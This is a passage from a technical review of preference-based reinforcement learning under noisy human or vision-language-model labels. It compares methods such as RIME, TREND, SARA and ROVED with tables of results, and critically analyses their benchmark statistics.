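| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

RIME did best on every task except Cheetah, where it tied with PEBBLE. The three label-saving methods did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods built to learn more from each label also depend more on the labels being correct.

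RIME also breaks down at higher error rates. With 1,000 labels on Walker, it scored 647 at 35% errors, 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. Using 10,000 labels raised the score at 45% only to 313. This may be because, in simple vote counting, random reversals at rate $\epsilon$ multiply the majority's margin by $1-2\epsilon$, and the number of votes needed to detect the margin grows with the inverse square of that factor. Even a method that used labels perfectly would therefore need 64 times as many at 45% errors as at 10%.

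### What each part contributes

Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of RIME one at a time.

| Version | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Warm start and reversal only | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
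| Warm start and lower threshold only | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| Full RIME | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, the warm start and the filter each helped little alone, but together they raised the score from 431 to 741. This is probably because Walker had only 1,000 labels, so without the warm start the reward model was too inaccurate to use for detecting wrong ones. On Button Press, which had 20,000 labels, the filter helped a lot even without the warm start.

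The moving threshold also mattered. The best fixed threshold reached only 468 on Walker and 65% on Button Press. On Walker, fixed thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1 did much worse than the moving threshold, even though its final value was between them. A lenient threshold early in training seems important, because an untrained model with a strict filter discards correct labels and then learns from what is left.

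Simpler remedies came surprisingly close on some tasks. One, adaptive denoising training (ADT), drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss. With 30% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE with ADT scored 572 on Walker and 74% on Button Press. RIME without its warm start scored lower on both, at 457 and 65%, though the runs varied too much to say that ADT is better. ADT also had an unfair advantage because the researchers capped the share of dropped labels at 30%, the true error rate, while RIME can be used without knowing that rate.

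Another remedy replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which equals the bounded loss of Muslimani and colleagues with $\alpha = 1/2$, up to a constant factor. It reached 71% on Button Press but only 453 on Walker. Label smoothing helped little, as in B-Pref.

### Five students and a backflip

To test RIME with people, Cheng and colleagues asked five students from unrelated subjects to teach Hopper a backflip. The students were told only the goal. Each trained one agent with RIME and one with PEBBLE, using 100 labels per agent. The program mixed the clips from both agents so the students couldn't tell which algorithm they were teaching. Labelling took each student about five minutes, or 20 including waiting time.

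Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted the hand-written backflip reward from the 2017 work. RIME still scored much higher than PEBBLE on that reward, and its agent did several backflips in a row.

This result is remarkable for 100 labels with so many errors, since 1,000 labels with 40% random errors took Walker only about halfway to its maximum score. Many of the students' "errors" may not have been random, or may not have been errors. OpenAI found the flip from its hand-written reward less elegant than the one learned from comparisons, so a student who disagreed with the formula may have been right. The backflip may also be an easy task, since Lee and colleagues had taught it with 50 labels of their own. With five people and one task, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

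### When the improbable label is right

Suppose the table-clearing robot discovers that it can spill coffee and wipe it up. The reward model has learned that wiping away dirt is good, so it predicts a high return for this behavior. The teacher compares a clip of spilling and wiping with a clip of ordinary tidying, and prefers the tidying.

If the model scores the spilling clip higher by 4, it gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.018. The loss of 4.02 is above the threshold of 2.35 from the earlier example, so RIME leaves the label out. If the model scores the spilling clip higher by 8, the probability is 0.0003 and RIME reverses the label, which records the teacher's objection to spilling coffee as a preference for it.

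Collecting new labels during training is one of the main defences against agents that exploit errors in the reward model. The most useful of these labels are surprising because they contradict predictions that the model makes confidently but wrongly. A filter that removes surprising labels therefore removes these corrections and weakens the defence.

Rare events cause a similar problem. If the robot drops a glass in only three of 500 pairs, the labels for those three pairs may look like exceptions to the rule that faster is better. Labels from the 20% of people who prefer a slow robot to chipped glasses may also look like exceptions.

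Discarding or reversing correct labels seems to have done little damage in the published tests. Cheng and colleagues also ran RIME with an oracle, so every label it removed or reversed was correct. RIME still outscored PEBBLE, 959 to 877 on Walker and 678 to 620 on Quadruped. The warm start may have made up for some lost labels, and these tasks may offer few chances to exploit the reward model. Uniform noise also suits the filter, because it puts many errors on easy pairs, where the model is most likely to be right. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found that an algorithm without a filter often did better when errors depended on the clips.

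### Three reward models and a demonstration

A model that selects its own training data can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly rewards only speed, it discards the labels that contradict this and becomes more confident. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with three reward models. In each batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss, and the second model trains on them. The second selects labels for the third in the same way, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they should make different mistakes.

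On Hammer with 40% of the labels wrong, this exchange worked better than letting each model pick its own labels, which worked better than PEBBLE. About 80% of the labels the models selected were correct, compared with 60% of all labels. In a batch of 100, that means keeping 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, and throwing out 28 wrong labels and 12 correct ones, a fifth of all the correct labels.

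The fixed share of 60% happens to match the share of correct labels at the 40% error rate. If only 20% of the labels were wrong, keeping 60% would discard at least a quarter of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues say that the share should ideally match the proportion of correct labels, which a user would have to estimate.

The second part of TREND is a few expert demonstrations, with one for Button Press, two for opening a drawer and three for Hammer. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. The demonstrations then make up half of each training batch for the policy, falling to a quarter after 50,000 steps. With 40% of the labels wrong, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. It also beat versions of PEBBLE and RIME that had the same demonstrations. Huang and colleagues then used a vision-language model to label the data.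 Over a third of its labels were wrong, but TREND still reached about 90% success on the drawer task.

Much of this success depends on the demonstrations. On Button Press with 40% errors, PEBBLE failed completely, and the three reward models without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding one demonstration raised their success rate to about 90%.

Comparisons are attractive partly because they work for tasks that people can't easily demonstrate, and a method that needs demonstrations loses this advantage. A person can guide a robot arm to a button, but nobody can easily steer Hopper through a backflip or a swarm of robots through its task. When people can demonstrate a task, giving one to three examples takes little effort. Comparisons still help on these tasks, since imitation alone did worse than TREND.

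The quality of the learned reward is harder to judge, because the demonstrations train the policy directly and don't enter the reward model's loss. They move the policy towards successful behaviour even when the reward is poor, and they give the teacher better clips to compare. A success rate of 90% therefore partly measures how well the policy can perform despite a faulty reward. Training a new agent on the finished reward model without demonstrations, as Ibarz and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much of the task the reward model had learned.

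### Ruling out reward functions in batches

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, don't try to find the wrong labels. Their program starts with all the reward functions that a neural network can represent, and each label rules out those that rank the two clips the other way round. Correct labels shrink the remaining set around what the teacher wants, but a single wrong label permanently removes the right reward function.

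To prevent this, the program handles labels in batches of ten and lets each batch vote. A reward function gets one vote for every label it agrees with. If the user assumes that at most two labels in ten are wrong, the program keeps every reward function with eight votes or more. In general, for a batch of $N$ labels and an assumed maximum share of errors $\gamma$, the minimum number of votes is

$$\lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor,$$

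where the brackets mean rounding down. The right reward function agrees with every correct label, so it always gets enough votes as long as the assumption holds. Unlike RIME's theorem, this doesn't require the model to be accurate already. It makes no difference which labels are wrong or why.

The limit is a weak point because it must hold in every batch. If a teacher errs independently on 20% of pairs, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two errors. The Walker experiments with errors needed 120 batches, so at least one would almost certainly exceed the limit. Xie and colleagues reversed a random selection of labels within each batch and set the limit to the true error rate. If they reversed exactly that share each time, the assumption was guaranteed to hold.

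A looser limit is safer but makes each batch less informative. If two of the ten labels are wrong, the correct reward function gets eight votes, but so does a bad one that agrees with both wrong labels and six of the correct ones, so the program keeps both. In the glass example, a reward function that ignores dropped glasses loses only one vote when a batch contains one pair with a dropped glass, so the program keeps it even though that pair is labeled correctly. Xie and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how many labels the method needs, but only for labels without errors.

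The method was robust to wrong labels. When their share rose from zero to 30%, its score on Walker fell by 9%, from 459 to 417, while the score of a baseline that learned rewards the way PEBBLE does fell by 38%, from 444 to 277. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, the method's score fell from 138 to 111 and the baseline's from 143 to 43. On Walker with 20% wrong labels, setting the limit to 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero caused a large drop in score.

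These figures aren't comparable with RIME's, because the agent used a planner that tries out action sequences in the simulator instead of learning a policy. The new method also averaged 16 reward models, while the baseline averaged three, so some of the gain may come from the larger ensemble. Xie and colleagues didn't test RIME or any other method designed for wrong labels.

### Rewarding resemblance to the winners

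*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA) drops the Bradley–Terry model. It splits up the labelled pairs and puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another. Clips from ties go into both sets.

One neural network turns each clip into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network combines the vectors of many clips into a single summary. In each round of training, the program splits the winners at random into two halves and does the same with the losers. It then adjusts the networks so that the two summaries of winners become similar to each other and different from the summaries of losers. Once training is over, it computes one summary $z^*$ of all the winners. The reward at step $t$ is

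$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*),$$

where $z_t$ is the vector for the agent's behaviour up to that step. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the agent earns reward for behaving like a typical winner.

A wrong label puts a bad clip among the preferred ones. If most of the other preferred clips are good and resemble each other, the bad clip has little influence on the summary. The method therefore assumes that most labels are right, that good clips have something in common, and that wrongly preferred clips don't form a pattern of their own. It never discards a label, but a preferred clip that is unusual for a good reason, such as the one in which the robot slows down to save a glass, has as little influence as one preferred by mistake.

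Breaking up the pairs also loses information. A good clip that lost to an excellent one counts as a loser, while a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as a winner. This is a bigger problem when the agent keeps improving, because clips that lose late in training may be better than clips that won early. SARA's experiments used fixed collections of behaviour. The SARA paper leaves labels that arrive during training to future work and doesn't compare SARA with RIME, which needs to ask for new labels as the agent trains.

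The comparison did include a simpler filter. The Preference Transformer is a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the researchers also trained it with ADT, which drops the labels with the highest loss. They used 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per task and reversed some of the labels at random. Averaging the published scores over the six main tasks gives the following results, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level:

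| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | With ADT | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 70.7 |

The filter slightly reduced performance when few labels were reversed and improved it when many were. One would expect this if the filter always removes some correct labels, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. SARA's average performance hardly changed with up to 20% of labels reversed. The paper reports that SARA's advantage over each competing method is statistically significant, but the test treats 24 combinations of task and error rate as independent when there are only six tasks.

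Every method in this comparison needs most labels to be right, and with human labels that isn't always the case. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels against the benchmark's own reward on a task where a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Random labels would contradict it about half the time, so the people may have been judging by something else, though small datasets can also produce figures like these by chance. A filter that learned the majority's pattern from the first dataset would tend to remove the labels that agree with the benchmark. Reversing every label in that dataset would raise the agreement from 40% to 60%, but no one could tell from the labels alone that they should be reversed.

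## Labelling errors that concentrate on hard comparisons

People mislabel some pairs of clips more often than others, because the two clips may look almost the same or the detail that decides between them may be too small to notice. The tests of RIME and TREND with scripted teachers instead reversed labels at random, whatever the clips contained. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) took RIME's code and replaced the random reversals with errors that depend on the clips, which they call feature-dependent noise.

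### Choosing which labels to reverse

The scripted teacher still starts from the oracle's answer and sometimes reverses it. With uniform noise, the probability of a reversal, $N$, is the same for every pair, but here it depends on the two clips. Li and colleagues tried four main types:

- With similarity noise, the teacher reverses the labels of the pairs whose clips are most alike. A clip of Cheetah is a list of 1,150 numbers, and one version of the noise uses the straight-line distance between two such lists. Another version first compresses each list to 128 numbers with a neural network.
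- With magnitude noise, the teacher tends to err when the clips differ greatly in one physical quantity. For the walking robots this is the torque at the joints, and for the robot arm it is how far the gripper moves.
- With margin noise, the teacher reverses the labels of the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the most nearly equal returns. These pairs change as the reward model learns.
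- With hybrid noise, the program gives each pair a weighted average of two scores, $\alpha s_{\text{feature}} + (1-\alpha)s_{\text{margin}}$, and the teacher reverses the labels with the highest averages. The feature can be similarity or magnitude.

Suppose a teacher with an error rate of one third labels three pairs of Cheetah clips. In pair A, both clips show almost the same stride. In pair B, the robot runs in one clip and slides forward on its back in the other, a motion that is rare in the reward model's training data. In pair C, it runs steadily in one clip and thrashes on the spot in the other. The numbers are made up, and all scores range from 0 to 1.

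| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth returns | 20.0 and 19.8 | 20 and 8 | 20 and 1 |
| Similarity of the clips | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Difference in torque | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Closeness of the predicted returns | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Similarity noise reverses the label of pair A, margin noise reverses that of pair B, and magnitude noise most likely reverses that of pair C. With $\alpha = 0.5$, pair A has the highest average (0.95) under a hybrid of similarity and margin, while pair B has the highest (0.75) under a hybrid of magnitude and margin. Uniform noise is equally likely to reverse any of the three labels.

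These teachers make more errors on hard comparisons than a confused person would. Someone who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time, but the margin teacher is wrong on every pair it selects. A guessing teacher would have to guess on 20% of all pairs to reach an error rate of 10%. B-Pref's Stoc teacher is more realistic because its chance of an error rises toward one half as the two returns get closer, but never exceeds it.

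Margin noise also depends on the reward model, which a human labeller can't see. Li and colleagues argue that pairs that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. That is plausible late in training, but at the start the reward model can't distinguish running from lying down, which no person would confuse.

The formula for magnitude noise has a different problem. If $\Delta$ is the average torque in clip 1 minus that in clip 2, the probability of a reversal is

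$$N = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\log(1+|\Delta|)}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, this gives 0.8, but it gives 0.2 if the program shows the same clips in the opposite order. Li and colleagues assume elsewhere that the order makes no difference. They leave the question of how often real people make these errors to future work.

### Results with RIME

The tests covered three locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer), with error rates from 10% to 40% and five runs for each setting. Walker and Cheetah had 1,000 labels, Quadruped had 4,000, and the arm tasks had 20,000 to 80,000. The table shows RIME's final return on three of the tasks. "Hybrid" combines similarity and margin.

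| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 40% | Hammer, 10% | Hammer, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 4,058 | 972 |
| Similarity | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 1,378 | 732 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 3,369 | 2,755 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 2,568 | 451 |
| Hybrid | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0.04 | 1,748 | 754 |

Li and colleagues compared uniform noise with eight kinds of structured noise on each locomotion task and five on each arm task, counting variants separately. The next table shows how many of these comparisons found that structured noise led to a lower return.

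| Error rate | Locomotion (of 24) | Robot arm (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 15 |
| 20% | 11 | 10 |
| 30% | 18 | 13 |
| 40% | 16 | 11 |

(The published summary gives eight instead of ten for the arm at 20%, but the published returns give ten.)

Li and colleagues emphasise the first number, 20 out of 24 or 83%, as evidence that structured noise is harder to filter even when errors are rare. This evidence is weaker than it looks because returns varied widely between runs. On Quadruped with 10% uniform noise, the average return was 575 and the standard deviation between runs was 270. By the published standard deviations, none of the 20 shortfalls is as large as two standard errors. The 24 comparisons also share only three baselines, one for each task, so if the five uniform-noise runs on Quadruped happened to go well, all eight comparisons on that task would be biased towards showing a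 shortfall.

The robot-arm results at 10% are more convincing. On Button Press, the return was 3,806 with uniform noise and between 3,069 and 3,599 with the other five kinds. Runs varied so little that all five gaps exceed two standard errors. On Hammer, similarity noise cut the return by two thirds.

The collapse on Cheetah at 40% is also far too large to be chance. Margin noise alone left a return of 2, while similarity noise alone left 270, so nearly all the damage seems to come from the margin part. Li and colleagues instead see the collapse as a sign of how much harm errors on similar clips do when the reward model is also uncertain.

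The hybrid of magnitude and margin was the only type that lowered performance more than uniform noise in all 12 locomotion settings. But the researchers tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the "optimum" for each task and error rate, which presumably means the most harmful one. This gave the hybrid an advantage, because uniform noise has no such setting to tune.

Structured noise was sometimes clearly easier to handle than uniform noise. With 40% errors on Button Press, RIME scored 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues also designed an adversarial type of noise to get past RIME's filter. It reverses the labels for which the reward model gives the wrong answer the highest probability, which a real teacher couldn't do without knowing both the right answer and the model's prediction. Adversarial noise badly hurt performance on the arm tasks, but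 on Walker RIME scored higher under it than under uniform noise at all four error rates.

### Why the same error rate can be harmless or ruinous

Reversing the label of pair A does little harm. The reward model learns to rank a clip worth 19.8 slightly above one worth 20.0, and an agent that follows this ranking loses 1% of its return. If the label of pair B is reversed, the reward model learns to rank an agent sliding on its back above one that is running.

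The filter can help with pair C, even though it looks just as dangerous. The reward model already predicts a large gap in favour of running, so the wrong label has a high loss and RIME discards or reverses it. This may be why magnitude noise was fairly easy to handle on the arm tasks, if large differences in movement usually go with large differences in return. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the errors follow a simple pattern that RIME can recognise. Their explanation is less convincing, because a network could also learn such a pattern as if it were part of the task.

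The filter can't detect a wrong label on pair B. When the predicted returns are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever clip the teacher prefers. RIME's final threshold was above 0.69 on both Walker and Button Press, so the filter would keep the label whether or not it was right.

Labels on uncertain pairs also have a large influence on the reward model. Suppose the model is trained on ten labels. On six pairs, it correctly predicts a reward gap of 3 and the labels agree. On the other four, it predicts no gap and the labels are wrong. Each correct label pulls on the predicted gap with a strength of about 0.05, and each wrong one with a strength of 0.5. The pull totals 0.3 from the six correct labels and 2.0 from the four wrong ones, so nearly 90% of it comes from the wrong labels.

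With uniform noise at the same error rate, each label on the four uncertain pairs would still be right 60% of the time, so on average these labels would train the reward model toward the correct preferences. The wrong labels on the six confident pairs would have a loss of about 3, which is usually high enough for RIME to exclude them late in training.

Margin noise could also reinforce its own errors. Once the reward model has learned the wrong ranking for sliding and running, it no longer predicts a close result for such pairs, so the teacher starts to label them correctly. But these correct labels now contradict a confident prediction, and the filter may remove them. This would fit the collapse on Cheetah, though nobody has tested it.

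On Walker, margin noise did no more harm than uniform noise, within the variation between runs. Perhaps the Walker pairs with nearly equal predicted returns also had nearly equal true returns, as in pair A.

Similarity noise does less harm when similar clips earn similar rewards. They usually do on Walker, where RIME did much better at 40% errors with similarity noise than with uniform noise. On Hammer, two clips can be close in every coordinate even though the hammer hits the nail in one and just misses it in the other. An error on that pair does a lot of harm, which would explain the large loss on Hammer at 10% errors.

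### Whether a filter still pays

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter for wrong labels. At least one of these three methods beat RIME in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. They conclude in the abstract that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings.

However, this compares RIME with the best of three rivals. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. Comparing the published returns for RIME and PEBBLE alone, over the noise types that both faced, gives a different picture:

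| Task | Settings in which RIME beat PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Quadruped | 24 of 28 |
| Walker | 20 of 28 |
| Cheetah | 10 of 28 |
| Sweep Into | 15 of 16 |
| Button Press | 15 of 16 |
| Hammer | 9 of 16 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but a filter built for random errors still seems to help on most tasks when the errors are structured. Cheetah is the main exception, and RIME only tied with PEBBLE on that task in Cheng and colleagues' own tests. SURF often did worst of the four. It uses its reward model to label extra pairs, which may multiply the teacher's mistakes.

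A filter can do better if its designer knows which comparisons the teacher is likely to mislabel. For similarity noise on Walker, Li and colleagues gave less weight to labels on the most similar pairs. This consistently beat ordinary RIME when they set the share of suspect pairs to the true error rate. When they instead assumed the rate was unknown and trained only on the less similar half of the pairs, it still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions require knowing what kind of error the teacher makes, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a strict assumption.

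### Vision-language models as teachers

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) as the teacher, which removes most of the human labour. Their program replaces each clip with a single image and gives the model a one-sentence task description, such as getting a ball into a goal. It first prompts the model to describe and compare the two images. It then prompts the model again, including this description, to answer 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if there is no difference. The program discards the pairs labelled −1 and trains PEBBLE on the rest.

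Google's Gemini-Pro was the teacher on six tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4V was the teacher on the seventh, folding a cloth. Their agents matched or beat those trained on an oracle's labels on every task except cloth folding. They did better than the oracle-trained agents on Sweep Into, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-written reward also gives points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into the hole.

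These results were obtained under favourable conditions. In the arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent so that the model would focus on the object. According to Huang and colleagues, the published code also started every attempt from the same position. When they randomised the starting positions and used Gemini-1.5-Flash, the method opened a drawer only about 20% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also sorted pairs into ten groups by how far apart the two images were in task progress. As this difference grew, the teacher generally made fewer errors and answered "no difference" less often. A vision-language model therefore errs in much the same way as people. In the chatbot study, people repeated their own choice less often when they had called one reply only "slightly better".

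### Nearly half wrong and still useful

Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba, on two tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and returns closer to zero are better. In Soccer, a robot arm must push a ball into a goal, and higher returns are better. They compared each model's labels with labels corrupted by uniform noise at the same error rate.

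| | 7 billion weights | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, error rate | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Return with the model's labels | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Return with uniform noise | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Soccer, error rate | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Return with the model's labels | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Return with uniform noise | 67 | 362 | 3 |

On CartPole, the smallest model's labels were barely more accurate than chance, but the agent still learned a usable policy, while an agent trained with uniform noise at the same error rate failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wrong labels were on pairs in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle.

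Suppose 90% of the pairs are near-ties, which the teacher gets wrong half the time, and 10% are clear, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46%, but on the clear pairs correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 90 to 10. If the error rate were 46% on every pair, they would outnumber them by only 54 to 46. That margin is ten times smaller, so a majority vote on a clear pair would need about 100 times as many labels to be equally reliable.

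The other results deserve little weight, because Li and colleagues used only one seed (a single training run) for the two larger models. On CartPole, uniform noise did better than either of these models' own errors, the reverse of the result for the smallest model. On Soccer, uniform noise gave a return of 362 with 36% errors and 3 with 30%, which makes sense only if single runs vary enormously. The paper also suggests that smaller, noisier teachers may be more effective, since the agent learned faster from the smallest model on CartPole, but the agent's final return with that model was the worst of the three.

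No agent solved Soccer with either kind of error. Some of the mistakes there were not on near-ties. In one published example, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as "outside of view" and preferred the other image. A reward model that learned from enough errors like this would penalise the agent for scoring.

### Error rates depend on the pairs

Newer or larger models can do better. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on up to ten tasks, with 100 image pairs per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash chose the right image in 91% of pairs on CartPole, 87% on Soccer and 84% on opening a drawer. The smallest Qwen model scored 50%, 55% and 67%, again close to guessing on the first two tasks. With Gemini's labels, Wang and colleagues' method solved Soccer in all test attempts, although Chen and colleagues counted only the best stage of each of three training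 runs.

Huang and colleagues found more errors on similar tasks. Gemini-1.5-Flash was wrong on 36.4% of the pairs for opening a drawer and on up to half of those for Hammer and Button Press, where both TREND and the method of Wang and colleagues struggled. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues used an older model and different pairs. A teacher that errs mainly on close pairs will have a low error rate on images from random moments of training and a high one on images selected because the reward model was unsure about them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer errors.

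The error rate can also be far above one half. CLIP, an older kind of model that scores how well an image matches a text, chose the right image in only 7% of the drawer pairs. Reversing its answers would give an accuracy of 93%, but a user would first have to discover that they were backwards.

Some labelling errors would remain even with a perfect model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a 2026 paper that uses a vision-language model's preference labels to build a shaping potential, points out that a flat image from a fixed camera may not contain enough information to determine the correct label. Its method limits the damage by adding the learned potential to a sparse hand-written reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. In one test, an oracle of adjustable accuracy replaced the vision-language model. When most labels were wrong, the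 agent tended to learn more slowly at first than with the sparse reward alone, but it eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong. This protection requires a correct hand-written sparse reward that the agent can find by exploring.

### Asking the oracle only when necessary

Large vision-language models are also slow. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues report about five seconds per query in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (March 2026), so 20,000 labels take about 28 hours. Their method, ROVED, first labels pairs with a model that needs much less compute, then asks an oracle about only some of them.

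The fast model turns the task description and each image into vectors, and gives an image a higher score the more closely its vector's direction matches the text's. The program adds up these scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better, which takes less than 0.009 seconds. On their own, such scores were too crude to train a robot arm successfully.

ROVED then applies RIME's two thresholds to these labels, but sends the oracle a limited number of the pairs that RIME would leave out. Every 3,000 steps it labels 128 new pairs, of which at most 32 go to the oracle. The oracle's answers train the reward model and also adjust the model that produced the initial labels, through small extra layers on top of it. These layers also learn to predict which action the robot took between two images, which helps them keep up with new behaviour. Without this prediction training,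 the success rate rose at first and then fell.

ROVED matched PEBBLE on eight robot-arm tasks with far fewer answers from the oracle. It needed about 50% fewer on most tasks, 64% fewer on Button Press, 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on opening a drawer. Starting from a lightweight model already trained on a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer, raised the reduction to between 75% and 90%. In the best case, 2,500 answers replaced 25,000, though this count seems to leave out the answers used for the earlier task. When Gemini-1.5-Pro served as the oracle on a few tasks, 10,000 queries did as well as 20,000.

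Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle may be a person or a vision-language model, but they don't say what they used in the main experiments. The oracle was almost certainly a program with access to the ground-truth reward, since each run used up to tens of thousands of answers and each task had five runs.

Outside a simulator, no oracle program exists, so a person would have to answer instead. That could change the results, because ROVED itself labels the pairs on which the lightweight model and the reward model clearly agree, and asks only about the doubtful ones. Many of those will be hard for a person, though not for an oracle.

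Suppose a person mislabels 5% of clear pairs and 35% of unclear ones, and half of all pairs are unclear. If the program asks about 1,000 random pairs, the person gives 200 wrong labels. If it asks only about 500 unclear pairs, the person gives 175, so the share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 35%. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests with an oracle, choosing doubtful pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random. With a person answering, that advantage could shrink or reverse.

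The person would also never see the mistakes that both models share. If the labelling model gives a high score to a robot hand that only appears to hold an object, the reward model can learn the same error from its labels. The loss on those labels is then low, so ROVED keeps them without human review. Having the person check a random sample of the low-loss pairs would take little effort, although someone watching through the same camera might make the same mistake.
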